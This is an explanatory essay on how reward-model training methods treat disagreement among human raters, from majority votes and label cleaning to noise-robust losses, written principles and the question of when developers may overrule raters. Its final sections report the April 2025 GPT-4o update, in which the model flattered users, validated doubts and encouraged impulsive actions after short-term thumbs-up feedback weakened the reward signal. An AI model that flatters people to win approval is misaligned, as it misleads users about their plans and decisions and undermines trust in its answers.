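Each account predicts every label with certainty, so the ratings give no evidence for one over another. A Dawid-Skene model that starts from the majority vote will report error rates of 0% for the seven raters and 100% for the three. These rates result from assuming a single truth and starting with the majority's labels as that truth, so they aren't evidence that the three raters made errors. A standard reward model gives the direct answers a lead of about 0.85 points, the logarithm of 7/3, whichever account is true.

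Assuming one truth does not give a simpler account, because "these three use the opposite standard" is as short as "these three are always wrong". This holds even though a second standard might seem to need its own list of 20 correct labels.

The developer could learn a little more from less regular data. Suppose the three raters dissent together on 12 pairs and side with the majority on the other eight. If each erred independently 60% of the time, the chance of this exact pattern would be less than one in $10^{17}$. Something must connect their answers, but it could be a shared value, false belief or misreading of the instructions.

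To choose between the accounts, the developer needs information from outside the table, such as raters' answers to questions with known answers. The developer could look up the law and ask all ten raters which answer in each pair states it correctly. If the three get this right and still prefer the referral to a lawyer, a mistake about the law probably isn't the reason. If they get it wrong, they might still prefer the referral after learning the law. The developer could test that by showing them the law and asking again which answer they prefer. The seven need the same test, because they could be the ones who are mistaken.

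Raters' stated reasons can show the developer what to check. "The direct answer gets the notice period wrong" makes a claim about the law, "I'd want someone to tell me to get advice" expresses a value, and "The guidelines say to refer legal questions" refers to the instructions. If all three raters independently give the same reason, they probably have something in common, but that reason still might not be why they chose as they did.

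Rater traits are the weakest of these sources. In Raj's data, six traits, including age, education and politics, explained very little of how people used the scale. The only clear link was between gender and baseline, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation. Even a striking pattern can be hard to interpret. If the three dissenters are all housing lawyers, they may know of risks that the direct answers leave out, or just think highly of legal advice. If all three learned the task from older guidelines, that probably explains their dissent, but whether their ratings are errors depends on which guidelines the developer wants them to follow.

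## What different training methods take from raters

In the tenants' example, seven of the ten raters prefer the direct answer and three prefer the one that sends the tenant to a lawyer. A developer who can't question the raters still has to train on their ratings. Depending on the training method, the three may be treated as mistaken, carry weight in proportion to their number, or hardly matter because a test or a written rule decides instead.

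| Method | What counts as value | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | what most raters chose | every minority label |
| Cleaning and filtering | ratings that fit other models or similar ratings | ratings that don't fit |
| Noise-robust losses | what raters would choose without random slips | a fixed share of the labels |
| Distributional and group models | every rating | nothing |
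| Checked correctness | preferences among answers that pass | preferences for answers that fail |
| Written principles | whatever the principles reward | ratings that conflict with them |

### Majority labels

Zhang and colleagues describe the majority vote as the standard way to combine several raters' labels before training a reward model. It works well when disagreement comes from independent mistakes. If each rater picks the right answer 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. But this assumes there is a right answer. If three of ten raters disagree because they want something else, the vote discards their preference, and the pair looks the same in the training data as one on which all ten agreed.

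Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried to measure how much such votes discard. They had 20 Malaysians judge answers to questions where cultural, religious or regional background might matter. For each question, three participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 85 of the 107 questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority, so a method that keeps only one winner would lose an answer that most raters accepted.

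The study found two or more majority-approved answers for 79% of the questions, which is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and accepting that share at random would have given about 80%. The result does show that people often accept more than one answer, which a forced choice hides. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and a reward model that scores every answer could score the runner-up nearly as high as the winner.

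### Cleaning by a committee of reward models

When only one rater has judged a pair, there is no vote to count. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used eight existing reward models as the voters instead. They checked how many of the eight agreed with each label in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, then treated the labels accordingly:

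| Reward models that agreed with the rater | Share of pairs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | reverse the label |
| One to three | 18.7% | remove harmlessness pairs, keep helpfulness pairs |
| Four to seven | 37.2% | keep |
| All eight | 37.1% | keep |

Yeh and colleagues take the first two rows, which make up more than 25% of the data, as a sign of serious unreliability. This treats disagreement with the committee as the measure of error, so they checked it by having three new annotators judge 160 of the pairs and explain their choices. Some of the original labels were clearly odd. For example, on a question about what to buy a dog for Christmas, the original rater preferred an answer that suggested letting the dog say what it needed over one that suggested a bed and toys.

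The researchers then looked at pairs on which both the whole committee and most of the new annotators rejected the original label, and attributed 64% of them to mislabeling. The rest involved subjective questions, different criteria or standards, or two bad answers. Reversing every label that the committee unanimously rejected therefore also reverses some that were not mistakes. The method does keep most pairs on which the reward models were split, because the researchers traced many of those disagreements to taste. It removes the disputed harmlessness pairs because both answers were often harmful or irrelevant, which left the rater with no good choice.

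On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o rated a model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as one trained on the original data. Accuracy at predicting preferences also rose from 72% to 83% with the cleaned data, but each model was tested on its own version of the test set. The cleaned version is probably easier for any model to predict because more of its labels match reward models' predictions.

Eight models can also share a bias. Yeh and colleagues say that such reward models typically learn from datasets like UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that two separately trained models tended to disagree with raters about the same pairs. One was a reward model trained partly on Anthropic's ratings, which still ranked 26% of the pairs against the rater's label. The other, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with the rater on 86% of the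 pairs where the reward model's ranking matched the rater's label both before and after training on those ratings. Where the reward model's ranking went against the label both times, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater on only 34% of the pairs.

Both models may have detected the same human mistakes, or they may share a preference that the raters lack. The same doubt applies to a unanimous committee, even if GPT-4o judges the results. Yeh and colleagues also suggest a milder use of the committee: asking annotators to recheck their labels when every reward model disagrees with them. Karl could then correct his misreading, and Maya could keep her preference.

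### Filtering out ratings that don't fit

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, remove suspicious ratings during training. Their method, SelectiveRM, represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers. It then matches ratings with the reward model's current scores for similar answers. A match gets a higher penalty if the answers differ in meaning or if the rating differs from the score. The developer sets the share of ratings to match, for example 70% if 30% seem likely to be wrong. The method matches that share with the lowest total penalty, and the unmatched ratings have no effect on that round of training.

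The researchers tested SelectiveRM by reversing some labels in three datasets and predicting the original ones. On the HelpSteer dataset, the average squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.080 with a standard correction for reversed labels, 0.066 with the best rival method and 0.063 with SelectiveRM. Language models trained with the filtered reward model were slightly safer. On one safety test, an AI judge's score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for one model and from 0.953 to 0.965 for another.

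The method assumes that correct ratings are more consistent with similar ratings than incorrect ones are. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when the errors follow a systematic pattern. If most raters trust confident prose, as Ines does, their mistakes will be consistent with one another. The filter could then keep those mistakes and drop ratings that reflect a minority's sincere taste, because they don't fit the majority's.

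Pan and colleagues also used a program called Cleanlab to estimate how many labels in public datasets were wrong. It flagged 1% to 6% of the labels in three datasets, but 39% in Anthropic's and 48% in one called SHP. The total number of labels listed for Anthropic's dataset is exactly twice its number of pairs, so the program probably checked each answer separately. A good answer that lost to a better one would then look mislabeled, which could explain much of the 39%.

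### Noise-robust losses

Instead of looking for the faulty labels, a developer can assume that a certain share of them are wrong and adjust for it mathematically. Suppose that a share $p$ of raters would choose answer A if nobody slipped, and that each label has the same chance $e$ of coming out reversed. The observed share is then $p(1-e) + (1-p)e$. *ROPO* (2024) proves that ordinary training on such labels leads to this observed share and not to $p$. Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

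$$p = \frac{\text{observed} - e}{1 - 2e}$$

For the tenants' example, where 70% of the raters choose the direct answer, the result depends heavily on $e$:

| Assumed flip rate $e$ | Corrected share for the direct answer | Gap in Bradley-Terry scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 1.61 |
| 0.3 | 100% | no limit |

Correcting for a flip rate of 0.3 turns a divided group into a unanimous one. That is right if the three raters made mistakes, but it erases their values if they sincerely want tenants to get legal advice. The split rules out flip rates between 0.3 and 0.5, because they would give shares above 100%, but it gives no reason to choose 0.3 over 0. A rate of 0.7 would give 0%, as in the mirror-image explanation in which people choose the opposite of what they want. Developers exclude that possibility by assuming $e$ is below one half.

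*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that values of $e$ from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. Estimating $e$ from agreement between raters can give too high a value. OpenAI's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which would imply a flip rate of about 0.16 if they disagreed only because of random slips. If some of their disagreement came from taste, the true rate would be lower, and a correction using 0.16 would remove some of that taste.

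Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build the correction into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let $L(A)$ be the usual training penalty when the label says A, and $L(B)$ the penalty when it says B. When the label says A, their method uses

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L(A) - e\,L(B)}{1-2e}$$

Suppose the model gives A an 80% chance, so that $L(A)$ is 0.22 and $L(B)$ is 1.61. With $e$ = 0.3, the corrected penalty is −0.82 for a label of A and 2.65 for a label of B. If A is the true choice and 30% of the labels are reversed, the average penalty is 0.7 × (−0.82) + 0.3 × 2.65, or about 0.22, the same as with clean labels. The random errors cancel out only on average, so any single label can still mislead the model.

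An older method, conservative DPO, also starts from an assumed flip rate but adds the two penalties, weighted by $1-e$ and $e$. With the same 70% split and a flip rate of 0.3, its target is a preference of 58%, while the target in Chowdhury and colleagues' method is 100%. Their method is meant to recover the choices raters would have made without slips, whereas conservative DPO makes the model less sure of every label.

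That recovery needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the error that is proportional to $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. A flip rate of 0.3 multiplies the bound by 2.5, so keeping the same guarantee takes about six times as many ratings as with no flips. At 0.4 it takes 25 times as many.

Chowdhury and colleagues report that their method held up better than ordinary and conservative DPO when they added noise to movie-review data and to Anthropic's ratings. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Both corrections slowed the decline in performance, but the decline was still noticeable at the higher rates. Ordinary reward models can also tolerate some random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting 25% of the labels reduced average accuracy on a standard benchmark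 only from 0.843 to 0.804.

In these experiments, researchers reverse labels at random and count the originals as correct. The results show that the methods can cope with errors like Tom's random clicks, but not whether the original labels contained other errors or how often a correction would erase a minority's values. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune the flip rate by cross-validation, choosing the rate that works best on held-out data. If those data have the same 70/30 split, they don't show whether the 30% made mistakes.

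Real errors may also be more common in one direction. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) notes that both *ROPO* and the method of Chowdhury and colleagues assume equal error rates in both directions. It shows that unequal rates are equivalent to a single average rate if the first answer is the better one half the time. Shuffling the answers would therefore turn Tom's habit of clicking on the left into random noise, but it wouldn't help with Ines, whose errors favor the confident answer wherever it appears.

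### Reward models that keep the disagreement

A developer who wants to keep the three raters' labels could train on all ten. But Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score divided pairs much like pairs on which raters agree, even when trained on every rater's label. For example, one model trained on combined scores from HelpSteer2 put the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

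Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict how scores are distributed. One predicts an average and a spread for each answer. Another predicts how likely raters are to give each score from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive an answer is by multiplying the chance of a 1 by the chance of a 5. The result is 0.25 if half the raters give the answer a 1 and the other half a 5, and 0 if everyone gives it a 3.

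The researchers tested the models using AUROC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair that raters disagreed about as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair they agreed about. Guessing scores 0.5. Standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The best distributional models scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 higher than comparable standard models, and predicted preferences about as accurately as the standard models did. Even the best model gets the order wrong about 35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues left training a language model on these rewards to future work.

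A predicted spread can also be hard to interpret. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons alone can't determine it, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They propose labeling each answer as bad, normal or good, which sets two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. An answer with an 84% chance of passing the lower threshold and a 50% chance of passing the higher one has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If its chance of passing the lower threshold is 69% instead, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2.

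In the experiments, these extra labels came from another reward model or an AI judge. A model trained on MultiPref with labels from one AI judge was right 80.4% of the time on a standard benchmark, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model. On a second benchmark it scored slightly lower, at 58.2% against 59.3%. The Bradley-Terry model didn't get the extra labels, so some of the gain on the first benchmark may come from information in the judge's labels rather than from modeling the spread.

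Fang and colleagues also found that answers chosen with a penalty for spread scored higher on a separate reward model. But such a penalty can hurt minorities. In the college example, the answer about the Pell Grant has the highest average value (4.8), but its spread is 7.6 because low-income students value it far more than everyone else does. If developers subtract the spread from the average, this answer comes last again.

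A reward model that predicts only an average score and a spread can't show whether raters split into two groups. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that predicts a probability for every possible score, so it can represent one group near the top of the scale and another near the bottom. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models.

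Other methods use information about raters, such as their backgrounds, to learn a separate reward for each group. According to Zhang and colleagues, most earlier tests of such methods used simulated disagreements. *PrefMoE* (2026) looks for different patterns of preference that aren't specified in advance, and gives each pattern its own part of the reward model. It improved results on simulated robot-control tasks. But a group can share a false belief as easily as a value, and a group model would then learn the belief as that group's preference.

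### From a 70% preference to a finished system

Even a reward model that records the 70/30 split exactly may not preserve it in the system's answers. RLHF usually maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. Using the formula for the best trade-off that Chowdhury and colleagues give, the trained system's odds of giving the direct answer are

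$$\frac{P(\text{direct})}{P(\text{referral})} = e^{\,\text{gap}/c}$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and $c$ is the strength of the penalty. With the gap of 0.85, the system gives the direct answer 70% of the time if $c$ is 1, and 84% of the time if $c$ is 0.5. If $c$ is 0.1, it does so 99.98% of the time. The three raters' preference is still in the reward model, but users will almost never see it.

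Now suppose the direct answer states the wrong notice period, and the seven prefer it because they believe it. A reward model that keeps the spread will correctly predict that 70% of raters prefer the false answer. It will therefore score that answer higher, and with a weak penalty the finished system will give tenants the wrong notice period almost every time. Noise correction with $e$ = 0.3 makes the problem worse by raising the estimated preference for the false answer to 100%.

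The distributional model has one advantage in that it may flag the pair as divided and prompt someone to look up the law. This works only if raters disagree, and the four who judged the lease agreed.

### Correctness from tests, searches and proofs

Developers can catch some errors without relying on ratings. A program can run code against tests, compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or verify a formal proof, and a search can find the rules on notice periods. Developers can then use ratings for what these checks leave open, such as which of two correct answers is clearer. Maya's choice of the wrong lease answer would no longer count in its favor, but her taste for thoroughness would still count when both answers were correct.

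The result depends on how the developer combines the check with the ratings. Suppose the ratings favor the false answer by 0.85 points and passing the check adds $w$ points. With a perfect check, the true answer scores higher only if $w$ is above 0.85. The AI fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study was right about 88% of the time. If it is equally accurate on true and false answers, it gives the true answer an average advantage of about 0.76$w$, so $w$ has to exceed about 1.1 for the true answer to score higher on average. A developer could instead reject every answer that fails the check, but this checker would reject about one correct answer in eight.

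DeepSeek used such a combination for its R1 model, released in January 2025. Rule-based checks rewarded correct math answers and working code, and learned reward models scored the helpfulness and safety of responses to general requests. Lambert's textbook describes a similar mix.

An answer can pass a test without being correct, as faulty programs did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Checks also cover only some of what people ask for. A search can establish the notice period but not how strongly an answer should recommend seeing a lawyer.

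### Written principles applied by a model

For questions that no test can settle, a developer can write down what a good answer should do and have a model judge answers by that text. The text may be a list of general principles or a rubric, which is a scoring guide with specific criteria. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a model used written principles to judge harmlessness, while judgments of helpfulness still came from human ratings.

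In the tenants' example, a rule such as "Answer legal questions directly when the law is clear" would favor the seven raters, and "Refer legal questions to a lawyer" would favor the three. Either rule would be consistent and easy to inspect, but it would express its author's values regardless of how the raters split. If the rule doesn't cover the question, the outcome depends on the model applying it.

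Zhang and colleagues used a common general-purpose prompt to have a language model judge pairs of answers. On MultiPref, the model picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs on which raters agreed and in 76.0% of pairs on which raters strongly preferred opposite answers. When one answer complied with a disputed request and the other refused, the model chose the compliant answer 68% of the time, chose the refusal 18% of the time, and called the rest ties. If it treated a referral to a lawyer as a refusal, it might therefore choose the direct answer that the seven raters want, although nobody had told it to.

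When both answers refused, it preferred refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help over those that didn't in 77% of comparisons, while refusals that plainly said the system could not comply won only 22%. In a separate test with unclear requests, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked what the user meant.

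Zhang and colleagues think both ways of handling an unclear request are reasonable. A more specific rubric could specify which one the judge should prefer, or that it should call a tie. They also used a distributional reward model to find prompts on which the judge's preferences might be unfair. Of the 50 prompts the reward model ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and eight were unclear requests.

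### A separate source for each dimension

These methods can be combined, with each used for the judgments it suits best. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close to recommending this. It suggests fact-checking, expert labels or searches for sources for fluent wrong answers, separate style labels for long-windedness, and specific guidelines and labels for each rule for conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. It does not test these suggestions.

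For the lease, a developer might take the truth of each answer from the lease itself, its style from raters and its potential for harm from written rules:

$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{truth} + w_2 \times \text{style} + w_3 \times \text{safety}$$

Suppose answer A scores 1 for truth and answer B scores 0, B scores one point higher for style, and the two are equally safe. A wins whenever the weight on truth, $w_1$, is greater than the weight on style, $w_2$. With a single overall rating, each rater decides how much truth and style should matter, and the developer never sees the weights they used. Taking each score from a separate source makes the weights visible, but the developer now chooses them, which raises the question of whether the developer should.

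Separate scores have drawbacks too. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked more factual errors in texts that were merely off-topic, so separate scores for truth and style may still both reflect a rater's general impression. Adding up the scores can also miss how the qualities interact. For example, extra detail makes a correct answer more useful but may only make a wrong one more convincing. A fixed formula may also omit something that matters to people, as Balagopalan and colleagues' rule omitted their caution about accusing someone.

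None of the trials above compares this arrangement with a single overall rating. Yeh and colleagues compared ways of cleaning the same overall labels. Fang and colleagues had AI judges score answers on several dimensions, but combined the scores into one before using them. A direct comparison would give both methods the same prompts and budget. One group of raters would give overall ratings, and another would judge only style, while checks determined factual accuracy and written rules covered safety. New raters who knew the relevant facts would then compare the two resulting systems.

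These trials also don't show which methods can distinguish a shared mistake from a minority value. Researchers could test this by giving most raters a false belief about some questions and recruiting a minority with a known, stable taste on others. A good method would remove the effect of the false belief and keep the effect of the minority's taste. Several of the trials reverse labels at random, which doesn't test whether a method can do either.

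## When developers may overrule raters

Even if a training method could distinguish a false belief shared by seven raters from a sincere preference held by the other three, the developer would still need a reason to overrule either group. According to Coyne, whether the developer has such a reason depends on what the raters are there to do, which developers rarely spell out.

### Three roles for raters

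Raters may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. In that role, they try to choose as the designers would, and the designers are free to change any rating they disagree with.

Raters may instead provide evidence. Some know facts, such as whether a drug dose is safe. Others show what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Designers still draw the conclusions themselves, though it is irrational for them to ignore good evidence.

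Finally, raters may have authority because of who they are. The designers agree in advance to act on the decision of a representative group, which Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", even if they think the decision is wrong.

| Role | What counts as an error | Whom to recruit | Is agreement a sign of quality? | How to combine ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | a choice the designers would not have made | people who judge as the designers do | yes, especially agreement with the designers | usually one verdict per item |
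| Evidence about facts | a false judgment | people with relevant knowledge | yes | usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about community views | a wrong picture of what the community thinks | a representative sample, or people who know the community well | no | keep the percentages |
| Authority | only an unreasonable reading of the question | a random or representative sample | no | by a fair rule, with majority vote as the starting point |

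Coyne doesn't list errors for each role, but his definitions imply the entries in that column. The first two rows roughly match two of the standards for calling a rating an error: the developer's instructions and external fact.

Ines chose the wrong lease answer because she believed it. If her role is to extend the developer's judgment or to give evidence about the law, the developer should correct her rating. But if she sits on a panel with authority to decide, her vote still counts, just as a ballot counts when the voter holds a false belief. The developer can show the panel the lease before it votes, but if the developer changed the votes afterwards, the decision would no longer be the panel's.

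Coyne thinks evidence and authority are compatible, because people may respect a jury's verdict both for its likely accuracy and for how the court chose the jurors. But a developer can't treat raters as both an extension of its staff and an authority, because picking raters who agree with the staff, and overruling them when they disagree, removes the independence that would give them authority.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

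Ouyang and colleagues are unusually open about using raters to extend their own judgment. They say they aligned the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also answered contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Coyne adds that applicants were at a disadvantage if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that they, their contractors or their customers are the right source of preferences. They also suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. This weighting would make little sense if the raters' only job were to copy the researchers' judgments.

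Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The researchers chose workers largely for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not remove people for disagreeing with them. They later found that they had agreed with the workers on about 63% of choices, where guessing would give 50%.

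Bai and colleagues themselves call the 63% poor. It would be a bad result if the raters were meant to extend the researchers' judgment, but it is harder to interpret if they were meant to contribute their own. Coyne classifies the project under evidence because the team hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". The crowd was small, and at one stage about 20 workers had supplied roughly 80% of the data. Nor was it a representative sample whose judgments could have authority over anyone.

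Workers still made clear mistakes under this hands-off approach. The team told them that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. It is hard to think of an interpretation of "helpful" that favors a dead link, so a developer could correct those ratings without imposing controversial values.

### A different role for each question

Coyne mainly recommends that developers split the task into separate questions and decide what raters are there to do for each one, rather than look for one role that suits every rating. He would put questions about a drug dose to people with relevant knowledge, and questions about offensive language to a sample of the community. The designers can decide whether the system sounds excited or neutral, because it is their product and no tone is objectively correct. He would give a representative panel the final say on politically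 controversial questions.

Coyne argues that a single process often undermines its own purpose. If a developer recruits a representative sample to find out what offends people, then drops everyone who disagrees with the staff, the remaining raters no longer represent the public. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. OpenAI told its contractors to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard to use. Some may have tried to guess company policy while others gave their own opinions, and Coyne suspects that such confusion partly explains why raters so often disagree.

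Splitting the task also makes it clearer who is responsible for the result. Coyne warns that a company could claim to have deferred to experts or the public while keeping most of the control. If the system then caused harm, the company would seem less responsible than it was.

But the choice of role can itself be controversial. One of Coyne's examples is whether a system should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the winner is a matter of fact, but would still let a representative panel decide whether the system answers, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Someone who thinks people are entitled to a true answer would not let a panel vote to withhold it.

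Coyne acknowledges that someone must still decide how much each separate judgment counts, and that this decision raises the same question about roles. He cites research in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than overall ratings. This research is a good reason to ask separate questions, but it doesn't show that each question needs a different kind of rater.

### What raters would want if they knew more

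Overruling Ines seems less high-handed if she would be grateful for it. The economist John Harsanyi defended this idea in general terms in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He thought that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for that person. But he distinguished the "manifest" preferences that people act on from their "true" preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for making the choice.

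Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment. Medicine A is actually the best, and B would hardly work. Ron presumably wants to get well, so A serves his own goal better than B does. Similarly, correcting Ines's rating serves her own wish for the tenant to get the right answer.

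Harsanyi concedes that nobody can observe these preferences. He calls them "theoretical constructs" and admits that we often lack reliable information about them. A developer can show a rater one fact and ask again, but can't show anyone every relevant fact. For most ratings, the developer would have to guess what the rater would have said knowing them all.

A developer may also be wrong about which ratings are mistaken. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ratings are mistaken, and a developer's check catches 80% of the mistakes but also wrongly flags 10% of the correct ratings. It flags 80 mistaken ratings and 90 correct ones. If the developer reverses them all, the number of wrong ratings rises from 100 to 110. A check that seems fairly accurate can therefore do more harm than good when most ratings are correct. Asking the raters to review the flagged ratings would be safer than reversing them.

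A correction can also hide a value judgment. Harsanyi excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again, and the preferences of people who have convinced themselves they like something because it seems sophisticated. A developer could dismiss Maya's taste for long answers on those grounds, even if she would defend it after careful thought.

Harsanyi gives less power to the person making the correction when he discusses drug addiction. An addict may want to quit, or may decide that the pleasure is worth the harm. Harsanyi would accept either decision as the addict's informed preference if the addict had considered the facts carefully. On this view, the developer should supply the facts and let the rater decide. But someone still has to determine which facts are relevant and how much thought is enough.

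Harsanyi would also ignore sadism, envy and malice when deciding what benefits society, even if they are among someone's true preferences. Developers could be equally open about such exclusions. If a rater knowingly prefers an answer because it humiliates a minority, a developer has good reason not to train on that rating. But the rater has not made a factual mistake, so listing the rating under "annotation errors" would present a moral decision as a technical one.

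### Words that both describe and judge

So far, we have assumed that a rater's judgment divides into a factual part and an evaluative part. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that this division fails for some words. Calling someone cruel both describes their behavior and condemns it. Putnam thought we could not isolate a purely factual meaning of "cruel", because knowing which acts the word covers requires some grasp of the moral outlook behind it. "Harmful" and "misleading", which developers ask raters about, seem to work similarly.

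Suppose an AI system truthfully tells a tenant that she can move out early, but doesn't mention the fee she will have to pay. To find out whether this is misleading, a developer could show the answer to 50 tenants and ask what they would expect to pay. If 15 of them expect to pay nothing, a rater who thought the answer would mislead nobody was mistaken.

But developers can't tell from the number whether 15 in 50 is too many, or whether tenants should know to ask about fees. Even choosing to test for beliefs about fees depends on a view of what matters to tenants.

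Still, a partial separation can be useful. Two raters who disagree about whether the answer is misleading might agree once they see how many tenants misunderstood it. If they still disagree, the dispute is probably about how much care a reader should take, and more testing is unlikely to resolve it. Putnam rejected a sharp dichotomy between facts and values but accepted that distinguishing them can be useful in some contexts.

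The factual parts don't necessarily add up to the full judgment, though. In Balagopalan and colleagues' study, for example, people's verdicts were more lenient than those reached by applying a fixed rule to factual answers. Coyne would let a panel with authority decide what counts as "harmful", but its view must be reasonable given the ordinary meaning of the word.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after expert testers had disagreed with users' ratings of it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, users complained, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called recent versions "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he also thought they had some very good parts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

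OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an updated model that flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

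Suppose a candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but two points lower on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If those ratings make up 30% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points higher overall. If they make up 40%, it scores 0.2 points lower. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse which answer training favors, even if no rater changes their mind. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights.

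The evidence before the release was mixed:

| Source | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of the model's abilities and behavior | generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | they seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | some said its behavior "felt" slightly off |
| Specific tests for sycophancy before release | none |

OpenAI says its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in internal hands-on testing, and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The company had to weigh a vague warning from a few specialists against favorable figures from users. It released the update because of the users' response and later called this "the wrong call".

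OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when user trials looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised a choice of default personalities and said it was exploring more democratic ways to collect feedback.

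In Coyne's terms, the expert testers were extending the company's judgment. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who had internalized the Model Spec, its written guide to how its models should behave. The users were supplying evidence, and it was good evidence that people liked the model. They were not a panel with authority, because nobody had asked them to decide how ChatGPT should behave. OpenAI mistakenly treated evidence that people liked the answers as strong evidence that the answers were good for users.

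### Was liking the answers a mistake?

One defense of the users' ratings is that it is reasonable to want encouragement. A person who has had a bad day may prefer a warm answer to a critical one without believing anything false. On this view, a company that overrules such ratings replaces its users' taste with its own.

Later events support this view to some extent. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but brought it back after some paying users objected. According to OpenAI (2026), they wanted more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. When the company announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model, 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. One of them wrote that every model could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o made them feel it.

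People who had used both models could compare them, so their preference is harder to dismiss than a quick click. But OpenAI had withdrawn the April update long before these users defended GPT-4o, so they were defending other versions of it. People can also like a model's warmth without wanting it to agree with everything.

Someone who thinks the users were mistaken can reply that praise is usually worth having only if it is sincere or accurate. Harsanyi argues that people want real success and respect and would not be satisfied with an illusion of them. A user who clicks thumbs-up on "Your business plan is excellent" probably takes the praise as a judgment of the plan. She might withdraw the click if she learned that the model would have praised the opposite plan just as warmly. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the model had sometimes told people what sounded nice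 instead of what was helpful.

The complaints after the release fit this account but do not prove it. The people who complained may not have been the ones who liked the model in the trial, and in its posts OpenAI doesn't mention asking the trial users again. Calling the model "sycophantic" doesn't settle the question either, because the word both describes a pattern of agreement and condemns it.

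Whether the ratings were errors depends on the standard. Under OpenAI's rules, at least the ratings that rewarded sycophancy were errors, because the Model Spec discourages it. If the standard is external fact, only approval of false or unjustified claims was an error, and OpenAI did not report how common those claims were. Nobody knows whether the users would consider their ratings errors on reflection.

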